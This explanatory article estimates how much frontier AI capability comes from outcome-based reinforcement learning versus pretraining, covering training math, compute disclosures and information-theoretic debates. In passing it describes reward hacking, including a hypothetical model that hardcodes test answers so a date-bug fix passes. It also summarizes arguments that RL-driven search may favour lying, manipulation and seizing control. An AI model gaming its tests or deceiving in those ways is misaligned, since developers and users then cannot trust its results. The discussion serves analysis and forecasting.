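# How much frontier AI capability will come from outcome-based reinforcement learning

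## The two stages of training and what RL's share of capability means

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of an enormous body of mostly human-written text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the results, and the training algorithm makes the successful kinds of attempt more common. For some years, developers used RL mostly to make models helpful and polite. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, RL has become central to how they improve models at mathematics, programming and long computer tasks. Researchers disagree about how much of future capability RL will supply. Its share matters for safety as well as for forecasting, because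 RL reinforces whatever behavior succeeds rather than copying what people do, as pretraining does.

### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or a piece of one. During pretraining the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": given the first three words, what counts is the probability the model assigned to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all N tokens:

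L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token i | all tokens before i)

The loss on a token is 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, 0.69 if it gave a probability of 0.5, and 0 if it gave a probability of 1. The average loss on text held back from training is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. The model that pretraining produces is called the base model.

The loss L does not depend on whether the text is true or whether the plan it describes worked. A good base model that sees half a forum post by a confused programmer will continue it with more confusion. But to lower L on proofs and debugging logs, a model has to learn a good deal about how people prove things and debug.

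### Rewarding what succeeds

Outcome-based RL repeats a short cycle: sample several attempts at each task, score them, and shift probability towards the better ones. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published an unusually full account of one such run. The Chinese company took its base model and applied RL directly, with no human-written examples of reasoning in between, to produce a model it named R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions and sampled 16 attempts at each. Simple programs did the scoring. For mathematics they compared the final answer with the known one, and for code they ran the submission against test cases. (A format reward, with equal weight, went to responses that kept the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.)

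A raw score means little until one knows how hard the question was, so the algorithm compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. The result is the attempt's advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every attempt matches the average, so the question contributes nothing to learning.

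The advantage then enters the policy gradient, the formula at the heart of this family of methods. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives its basic shape, which with the advantage as the score reads:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Δθ for the change to them. The situation s is everything in the model's context so far, including the output of any tools it has used, and a is the token it generated next. πθ(a | s) is the probability the model gave that token, and ∇θ log πθ(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make it more likely. The update makes each token of an attempt more probable if the attempt scored above the average and less probable if it scored below, in proportion to the difference.

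The formula follows from maximising the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible attempts of each attempt's probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on θ. Because the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of the sum is an average that a developer can estimate from sampled attempts. The log-probability of an attempt is also a sum, with one term for each choice by the model and one for each response from its surroundings. The terms for the surroundings do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero. A developer can therefore train a model to use a compiler or a website without a mathematical description of either, needing only to run the software and score the results.

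DeepSeek's method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces a useless detour on the way to a right answer as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Only repetition over many attempts separates the two. Still, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

Training on human preferences, usually called RLHF, uses the same gradient. People, or a model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. That prediction serves as the reward, so the training selects for answers people approve of. Lambert uses two prompts to show how this differs from outcome-based RL. An explanation of opportunity cost has no single right answer, so a reward model has to rate qualities such as clarity and helpfulness.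 The sum of the primes below 20 is 77, which one line of code can check, so outcome-based RL can reward the correct result directly. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, because longer training on them led to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

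The line between the two has since become less clear. RL environments are the tasks, with tools and scoring rules, on which models practise. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) notes that these environments now rely heavily on language models as graders wherever no program can check the result. This training still rewards the final result, but the grader's mistakes affect the reward.

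### Two sources of planning

Suppose a developer gives a model a program that crashes on certain dates in February, along with automatic tests and the tools to edit and run code. The model reproduces the crash, traces it to a function that assumes every month has thirty days, rewrites the function and runs the tests. Why does it take these steps in this order?

One answer is imitation-derived planning, in which the model plans this way because its pretraining text contained plans of that kind. Bug reports, tutorials and code reviews are full of programmers who reproduce a fault before they touch the code, and a model that predicts such text well will do the same. The other answer is outcome-selected planning, which comes from RL. The model made thousands of attempts at similar faults, those that began by reproducing the crash passed the tests more often, and the gradient made that opening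 more likely.

The two stages of training lead to the same visible behavior as long as what people usually do also scores well. The difference shows when an attempt to fix a date bug skips the diagnosis and adds a line that returns the expected answer for exactly the dates in the tests. The tests pass, the reward is 1, and RL strengthens the trick just as it would strengthen a real fix. RL can also strengthen a good method that few programmers have the patience for, such as checking every date in the calendar's 400-year cycle before and after the change.

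Most real plans will come from both pretraining and RL, since RL can reinforce only what the model tries, and its early attempts come from what the base model already does. Partway through R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek's researchers saw the model suddenly start writing "wait" more often when it rechecked its work. People use "wait" the same way, so pretraining very likely supplied the habit, while outcomes set how often the model used it. A sensible test is to ask how often the model would plan this way if nobody had scored its attempts. If a base model reproduces the crash first in 5% of attempts and the RL-trained version does so in 90%, then outcomes account for 85 of those 90 points, even though people invented the method.

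Some well-known arguments about catastrophic risk depend on this difference. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very bad imitation of one, and training for resemblance discourages such behaviour. They contrast imitators with RL agents that plan over the long term, which developers train for competence rather than likeness to people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that achieves impressive things by copying skilled people from AI that searches for whatever actions bring about a result. He expects the search to be ruthless by default, because it favours lying or manipulation wherever they help. He attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation, but expects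 superintelligence to need the search. In the comments, one reader objected that RL makes up a growing part of training, and that RL on top of human imitation might produce agents whose goals stay human-like. Byrnes replied that if such a system went on learning from its own discoveries, the influence of pretraining would fade until the objective decided everything. Both sides can accept that a modern model combines imitation and RL, but they disagree about how far outcomes can come to dominate before the human-like part stops constraining the rest, so the size of RL's share matters.

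### What "RL's share" can mean

The easiest share to define is RL's share of training compute, the fraction of all the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model that went to RL. Outsiders seldom see the figures, but Lambert cites an estimate that post-training and RL would take more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute by the end of 2026. This share doesn't measure how much RL improves a model, because a stage could use half the compute and produce a tenth of the improvement, or the reverse.

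People who ask how much RL matters usually have something else in mind, its share of the gain in capability. Here the trouble is deeper than missing data. Take a weak and a strong base model, and score each on some benchmark before and after RL:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base | 20 | 30 |
| Strong base | 40 | 70 |

Suppose an older model, with a weak base and no RL, scores 20, and a newer one, with a strong base and RL, scores 70. RL would raise the weak base from 20 to 30, so crediting RL first gives it 10 of the 50 points and leaves 40 for better pretraining. The strong base scores 40 without RL, so crediting pretraining first gives it 20 points and leaves 30 for RL. RL's share is therefore 20% or 60%, depending on which is credited first, even though all four scores are known exactly.

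The cause is an interaction between RL and pretraining. RL alone adds 10 points to the weak base and better pretraining alone adds 20, which leaves 20 points that appear only when both are present. No fact about the models determines how to divide those 20 points. One can split them evenly, as the Shapley value from game theory does, which gives RL 40% of the total gain, but that is a convention about fairness. Measuring what is lost when each ingredient is removed doesn't settle the division either, because removing RL loses 30 points and removing the better pretraining loses 40, which together exceed the whole gain of 50. RL's share also depends on the scale. If the scores are percentages and one measures progress in log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0 and 100, the same table gives RL between 24% and 56%.

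This matters in practice because real training has such an interaction. DeepSeek's researchers first tried RL on bases of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME, then saw substantial gains with bases of 32 billion and up. Size is only part of what makes a base strong enough. In a separate run, they applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, and it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally fine-tuned version.

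*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically one way the interaction can arise. Its learner is rewarded, and so updated, only when it makes T correct decisions in a row. If each decision is right with probability P, this happens in a fraction P^T of episodes (complete attempts). With six decisions, a learner that guesses, and so is right half the time, succeeds once in 64 episodes, while one that is right 80% of the time succeeds about once in four. Pretraining also limits how low RL can bring the error. In the model, the error that remains after long RL is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so four times the data halves it. The learner is drastically simplified, with features that stay frozen after pretraining, but early rewards would be rare without that simplification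 too.

The most direct measurements come from chess. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning traces, and then ran RL on puzzles, with a reward only when every move was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after a given amount of RL. The improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute also grew with the amount of pretraining data. Their fitted law is

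R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where R is the score after RL, L the pretraining loss, N the model's size, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The last term multiplies something pretraining determines by something RL determines, and a product has no natural division between its factors. The same pattern appeared in a language model with a billion parameters that they trained on mathematical text. These are small models, and Shen and colleagues present the law as a local fit, so its coefficients say little about frontier systems. The dependence of one stage's returns on the other is the part likely to carry over.

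Narrower questions can be answered. One is how much a model would lose without its RL, which is 30 points for the model in the table. Another is where to put the next unit of compute. In the chess experiments, the best split gave RL about 20% of the compute for a model with 50 million parameters and about 28% for one with 680 million. Giving RL 28% of the compute doesn't imply that it produced 28% of the skill.

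The risk arguments depend on RL's share of planning, the fraction of a model's planning that outcomes selected, which can't be inferred from either of the other shares. In the February bug example, a base model might nearly always start by reading the code, which leads to a fix 60% of the time, and very occasionally start by writing a script to provoke the crash, which works 65% of the time. Enough RL will move most attempts to the script. The score rises by five points at most, so RL's share of the gain looks trivial, even though outcomes have now selected nearly all of the model's planning on such tasks. Even a careful measurement of RL's share of planning would miss some of RL's influence if the pretraining text included work by earlier RL-trained models, because the new model would learn by imitation plans that outcomes had selected in an earlier one.

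## Compute records: how much RL developers have done since 2024

Developers have published little that can be used to calculate RL's share of training compute. OpenAI has given a ratio between two models but no absolute amount, DeepSeek has given hours of chip time, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, showed a chart at a launch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gathered the public figures in May 2025 and added its own estimates. Public information since then is patchier. The most explicit statement comes from the company behind the code editor Cursor. It reportedly said that post-training (everything after pretraining, including RL) had used more compute than pretraining, but the source is a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), which is weak evidence.

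In the table, a disclosed figure comes from the developer, an inferred one follows from something the developer showed, and an estimated one is an outsider's calculation.

| Date | Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | OpenAI o1 to o3 | Up about tenfold | Unknown | Ratio disclosed; that it refers to RL is inferred |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 H800 GPU-hours | 3.75% of GPU-hours | Disclosed |
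| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6×10²³ FLOP | About 20% | Estimated by Epoch AI; almost certainly too high |
| By May 2025 | Nvidia Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
| By May 2025 | Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated from disclosed settings |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | No amount given | Roughly equal | Inferred from xAI's chart |
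| By May 2026 | Cursor Composer 1.5 | Up twentyfold on the same base | Post-training exceeds pretraining | Disclosed, known secondhand |
| 2026 | Most Claude models | Under 10²⁶ FLOP, pretraining included | Unknown | Total disclosed by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish |
| Late 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, all computing | 55% of the total, with other post-training | Pretraining takes 7% | Estimated by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis |

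### The early runs

OpenAI's tenfold figure comes from a chart that plots AIME scores against training compute. Epoch AI takes the axis to mean RL compute alone, because an early version of o1 scores around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that were its total training compute, it could hardly solve any AIME problems. The idea that RL compute grows tenfold every few months comes from combining OpenAI's figure with the four-month gap between o1 and o3.

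DeepSeek's run is the best documented, and it shows how much the choice of unit matters. R1-Zero took 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, compared with about 2.7 million for pretraining its base model. Epoch's estimate for R1, 2 trillion generated tokens and 6×10²³ FLOP, is hard to reconcile with R1-Zero's GPU-hours. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 100,000 GPU-hours allow at most 3.6×10²³ operations. The token count is further off. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or 5.3 million attempts, so 2 trillion tokens would mean about 376,000 tokens per attempt. R1 had further RL, but its final RL stage ran for only 1,700 steps.

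If an attempt instead averaged 10,000 tokens, the FLOP per token implied by Epoch's estimate would put the whole run at about 1.6×10²² FLOP. That is about 0.5% of pretraining FLOP, although RL took 3.75% of the chip time. RL is expected to do less arithmetic per hour of chip time because the model writes each attempt one token at a time, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In pretraining, a chip processes many tokens of a text at once. RL's share of chip time or money will therefore tend to be larger than its share of FLOP.

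The RL compute figures for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra could easily mislead, because they leave out RL done on other models that contributed to their abilities. Before the RL, Microsoft fine-tuned Phi-4-reasoning on examples of reasoning, many of them written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia fine-tuned Nemotron on examples that included many written by R1. Phi-4-reasoning then had 90 steps of RL, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each, which makes about 46,000 attempts. Nemotron had far more RL, though still under 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original base model. Both did well on benchmarks, and Nemotron scored about as well as R1 and o1.

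Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on the RL stage, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to increase this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. By Epoch's conversion, hundreds of millions of dollars bought on the order of 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute used in the largest training runs of the time.

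### What a tenfold increase costs

While RL is a small part of the budget, a developer can multiply it many times over and hardly notice the bill. Call the compute for pretraining 1 and the compute for RL r. If the developer multiplies RL by k and leaves pretraining alone, the total grows by a factor of

(1 + kr) / (1 + r)

The table below shows the calculation for a tenfold increase. The last column shows how long a developer would wait for the extra compute if its total training compute grew fourfold a year, the rate Epoch reported in 2025.

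| RL at the start, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after | Growth in total | Wait at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09× | 3 weeks |
| 3.75% | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.33× | 2 months |
| 20% | 1.20 | 3.00 | 2.5× | 8 months |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5× | 15 months |

The same arithmetic gives the fastest rate at which RL compute can grow. If a developer's total compute budget quadruples in a year and all the new compute goes to RL, RL compute grows by a factor of 4 + 3/r. That factor is about 300 when RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute and 7 when the two start equal, and it falls towards 4 as r increases. RL compute grows by less if the developer also makes its pretraining runs bigger.

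Estimates of how a whole company divides its compute can give RL a much larger share than it has in any single model, because the company can pretrain one base and build several models on it. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o, and for 18 months relied on post-training and more RL for its improvements. Suppose pretraining a base takes 100 units of compute and a company builds five models on it, each with 40 units of RL. RL is then 29% of the compute behind each model, but 67% of the company's total training compute.

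### Epoch AI's forecast and its outcome

In a May 2025 forecast, Epoch applied this budget limit to the growth in RL compute from o1 to o3. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with total frontier training compute, which was then somewhat above 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps within a year. After that it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. Epoch also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems, and that RL might not carry over well from mathematics and code to work that is harder to check.

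RL compute needed to grow about 170-fold from Epoch's figure of 6×10²³ FLOP for R1 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a little over two tenfold steps, which would take seven to eleven months at one step every three to five months. The error in the R1 figure changes this forecast little, because starting from 1.6×10²² FLOP instead would add about one and a half steps, or at most eight months.

RL compute soon caught up with pretraining compute in some models. xAI's chart for Grok 4, published two months after Epoch's forecast, suggests the two were equal, and Composer 1.5 later used more compute for RL than for pretraining. But both comparisons are with the same model's pretraining, whereas Epoch was forecasting when RL would match the largest total training budgets in the industry. A model with a modest base can use more compute for RL than for pretraining and still be far below 10²⁶ FLOP.

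The predicted slowdown must also have happened, because the earlier pace would soon have become impossible. Tenfold growth every four months from January 2025 to December 2026 would have multiplied RL compute more than 500,000 times. R1-Zero used about 10²³ FLOP if its chips ran at 30% of their full speed, a typical figure for large training runs. Growth at the earlier pace would have brought a single run to about 6×10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of just over a million H100 chips, and OpenAI's at 1.74 million. At the same 30%, a million H100s would need more than six years for such a run.

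It is much harder to say whether growth has since settled at fourfold a year. The only later growth figure in the table is Cursor's twentyfold increase, and a smaller developer that starts well below the frontier has room for an increase that large.

### The total for Claude models in 2026

In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, gave a rare absolute figure for the compute behind the company's models, which he said people tend to overestimate. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases much less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the pretraining losses and capability scores that Anthropic published at about the same time. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act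 both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the total includes post-training and RL. If it left out RL, it would be of little use for judging the forecast. This account is secondhand and doesn't specify whether the total also covers abandoned runs or the models that grade attempts. If it is accurate, pretraining and RL together used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of these models. RL alone could still have used hundreds of times more compute than R1-Zero's RL did.

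This doesn't fit well with Epoch's view that the largest training runs keep growing. Those runs had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2025, and fourfold growth a year would have taken them to about 9×10²⁶ by December 2026. Most Claude models stayed below 10²⁶. So RL may well have caught up with pretraining at Anthropic, as Epoch expected, but most Claude models used less compute for both combined than Epoch expected RL alone to reach.

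However, McCandlish said "most", and the exceptions could be the models that matter here. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is compatible with larger totals for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. He considered 3×10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, and he halved that guess after the disclosure, which suggests that even careful outside estimates can be off by about a factor of two.

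Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low totals to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, he argues that better methods have raised capability so much that a training run's FLOP are now a poor guide to what the model can do. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research, although experiments, synthetic data and RL would still take enormous amounts of compute. An outside evaluator's finding supports his view. Globaia reports that METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, found that its models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

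Even an exact figure for Anthropic's RL compute would cover more than outcome-based RL. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an RL stage that teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, as well as to solve science problems and write code.

### How whole companies divide their compute

The largest claims about RL's share of compute concern whole companies rather than individual models. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their compute from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2026. Over that period, the estimate has pretraining falling from 67% to 7% of their combined compute, and post-training and RL rising from 5% to 55%.

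Spending on pretraining appears to have grown even as its share fell. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, total spending would have grown 20-fold to 45-fold over the two and three-quarter years of the SemiAnalysis estimate. Spending on pretraining would have at least doubled, and perhaps grown almost fivefold, while spending on post-training and RL would have grown 200-fold to 500-fold, or sevenfold to tenfold a year. This rough calculation applies one estimate to another, but it suggests that RL, averaged over the whole period, grew faster than the fourfold annual rate Epoch expected after convergence and far more slowly than it did between o1 and o3.

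Anthropic's own publications support only part of this. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. SemiAnalysis's figure for everything other than training in late 2026 is 38%, roughly comparable to the filing's share for serving customers.

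Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that the public should be able to track compute allocation. Its snapshot covers 13 to 20 July, when about 6% of research and development compute went to safety work. Press reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research, whereas IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives it as safety's share within AI-driven research. On either reading, the figures don't separate RL from pretraining, so they can't confirm the SemiAnalysis estimate.

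Devoting half of a company's compute to RL seems inconsistent with training models that each need less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A million H100s at 30% of full speed perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days, so 55% of that capacity over a year would be enough for more than fifty models at McCandlish's limit. Slow generation probably explains much of the difference. If RL uses the chips as inefficiently as R1-Zero seems to have done, the same chip time yields enough FLOP for about eight such models. But a good deal of compute remains unexplained, because many Claude models used much less than 10²⁶ FLOP and Anthropic's fleet grew during 2026.

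Some of the remainder is used for work around the training run. Lambert points to the language models that grade attempts, tasks that last for hours, and the monitoring of agents, which OpenAI said added about 20% to the inference compute it monitored. Experiments are probably another large item. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心, and finding out which of them teach a model anything takes experiments. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that parallel experiments on problems and reward models could make developing a reasoning model cost far more than its main training run.

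## Theory: how much a model can learn from one outcome

Records of RL compute don't measure how much a model learns from it. The best-known argument that it learns very little per unit of compute is philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, the model can learn from every token of text. In outcome-based RL, it may write thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a single pass-or-fail grade. Ord concludes that an hour of RL offers a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pretraining.

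### What a pass or a fail can carry

Information theory measures a result by how surprising it is. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so one side of a fair coin carries 1 bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about 10. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, a pass carries −log₂ p bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, the entropy of the result:

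H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The formula gives the most information a result can convey on average about anything, including which of the model's habits are worth keeping. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the chance of passing, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts, and each fail carries about 0.014 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

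To compare this with pretraining, Ord divides the one bit by the number of tokens in an episode. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and its May 2025 update used about 23,000, so he takes 10,000 as a conservative figure for early reasoning models. That gives 0.0001 bits per token.

Text carries far more information than an outcome does. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that predicts from token frequencies alone can learn about 11 bits from the next token, and a model that also uses the context, as it does for most of pretraining, can learn about 3. Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4, which he estimates has about 10¹² parameters, or 3×10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on 10¹³ tokens of text. That is enough storage for 3 bits per token.

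| Success rate | Bits per result | Bits per token, 10,000-token episode | Pretraining's advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.0000011 | 2,600,000× |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000× |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.00005 | 64,000× |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000× |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.00005 | 64,000× |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000× |

Episode length affects the ratio just as much. At a 50% success rate, pretraining's advantage is 3,000-fold for 1,000-token episodes and 3 million-fold for million-token episodes.

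The success rate also changes during training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that replies to Ord, credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with pointing out the consequence, which is that pretraining has to raise the success rate to a workable level before RL can learn much. If an untrained model were taught to predict text by RL, it would guess one token out of 100,000 and be told only whether the guess was right. Each guess would provide 0.00018 bits on average. Showing the model the right token would provide 16.6 bits, about 90,000 times as much, even though the episode is only one token long. The success rate has to rise by several factors of ten before the outcomes provide much information.

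The model also learns less from each outcome as its success rate nears 100%. Ord notes that this could hamper training for reliability above 99%, which many practical uses require. Between the extremes, developers can keep the success rate near 50% by moving to harder tasks as the model improves.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies the count to a whole training run. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplies that much in 1.8 million tokens, about the length of fifteen novels. Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during the run, and pretraining on fifteen more novels would probably not produce that gain in a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

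The lab's own experiments suggest that the count is right and that RL adds little information to a model. They used LoRA, which freezes a network and trains a small add-on instead. In a run on mathematics problems that supplied at most 320,000 bits, training an add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the full model.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used RL to adjust only 13 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each of which scales a fixed random pattern of changes across the network. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and anyone with the original model and the random patterns could rebuild the trained model from them. RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions,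 reached only 83% with the same 13 numbers. On six harder benchmarks, RL on 196 parameters kept 87% of the improvement from training the whole network.

Llama models, however, needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same result, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the knowledge was already in the network and that RL mainly changed the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. So 208 bits probably added little new knowledge to the model, but they were enough to produce most of the gain on the benchmark.

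*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows why, in general, the number of bits doesn't limit the gain. Choosing one of eight finished models conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, but a single bit can be enough to pick a perfect model over a poor one. The improvement depends on which models are available, while bits measure only how far the choice narrows them down.

In RL, the model generates the candidate solutions itself. Suppose it solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and we keep only the successful ones, in their original proportions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is then log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits between the new distribution and the old. This holds whether a solution runs to ten tokens or ten thousand, because the model can already produce it and the rewards only have to single it out. A solution that turns up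 once in a billion attempts would take just 30 bits to single out. But the model would need about a billion attempts to produce it once, so the number of attempts needed would stop RL long before a shortage of bits did.

The bits from rewards may also be more useful than the bits from text. Ord concedes this, noting that whether a task succeeded nearly always matters to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters to anything. Late in pretraining, much of the 3 bits per token comes from unpredictable wording of this kind. Morris and colleagues argue that the features of an attempt that help it succeed correlate with the reward, while the rest average out over repeated attempts. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so supervised fine-tuning has to teach the model the incidental wording along with the method.

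*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* bases much of its argument on this difference. As evidence, it says that RL works better than fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, which gives a loss on every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because that kind of fine-tuning also uses the outcomes to decide which attempts to keep, and its first update points on average in the same direction as a policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0. RL's advantage more likely comes from also using the failures and from sampling fresh attempts after each update.

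The essay is more convincing about what a strong base model contributes. RL can make a small, precise change to a model that nearly has a skill, but it can't teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore first train the model on text that resembles the RL tasks, a step called "mid-training". This raises the model's success rate before RL begins, so RL has less left to teach.

Learning from its own attempts also shows a model where its plans fail. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical analysis, attributes RL's advantage over supervised fine-tuning mainly to this exploration. Fine-tuning on example plans can teach a model that two steps tend to appear together, even when neither leads to the other. However, the analysis also finds that basic policy-gradient training makes the model's solutions less and less varied. *Binary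 Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that nothing prevents this because every policy that always succeeds earns the same expected reward, however many different solutions it produces.

Ord suspects that RL succeeds on so few bits by giving up breadth. DeepMind's Go agent was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe, whereas pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, and the early GPT models had abilities that surprised even the people releasing them. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL grows. The reply essay also predicts uneven abilities, but attributes them to developers rewarding only some kinds of task. That explanation fits the arithmetic better. If it takes 6.6 bits to make a habit that appears in 1% of attempts nearly universal, R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits could in principle do this for 800,000 unrelated habits. Real training is nowhere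 near that efficient, but the margin is wide enough that a model's narrowness probably comes more from its RL environments than from how few bits its rewards carry.

### A constant handicap and a growing one

In *How well does RL scale*, Ord used the shortage of information to help explain a second claim, that RL compute must grow about 1,000,000-fold to achieve what a 100-fold increase in pretraining once did. A reader replied in the comments that a shortage of this kind can't explain such slow progress. Suppose a benchmark score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute C:

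S = a + b log₁₀ C

If RL gets 10,000 times less out of each unit of compute, C becomes C/10,000:

S = a + b log₁₀(C/10,000) = (a − 4b) + b log₁₀ C

The line is lower by 4b, but its slope is still b. If b is 10 points, RL starts 40 points behind, and each tenfold increase in compute still adds 10 points. The slope falls only if the handicap grows during training.

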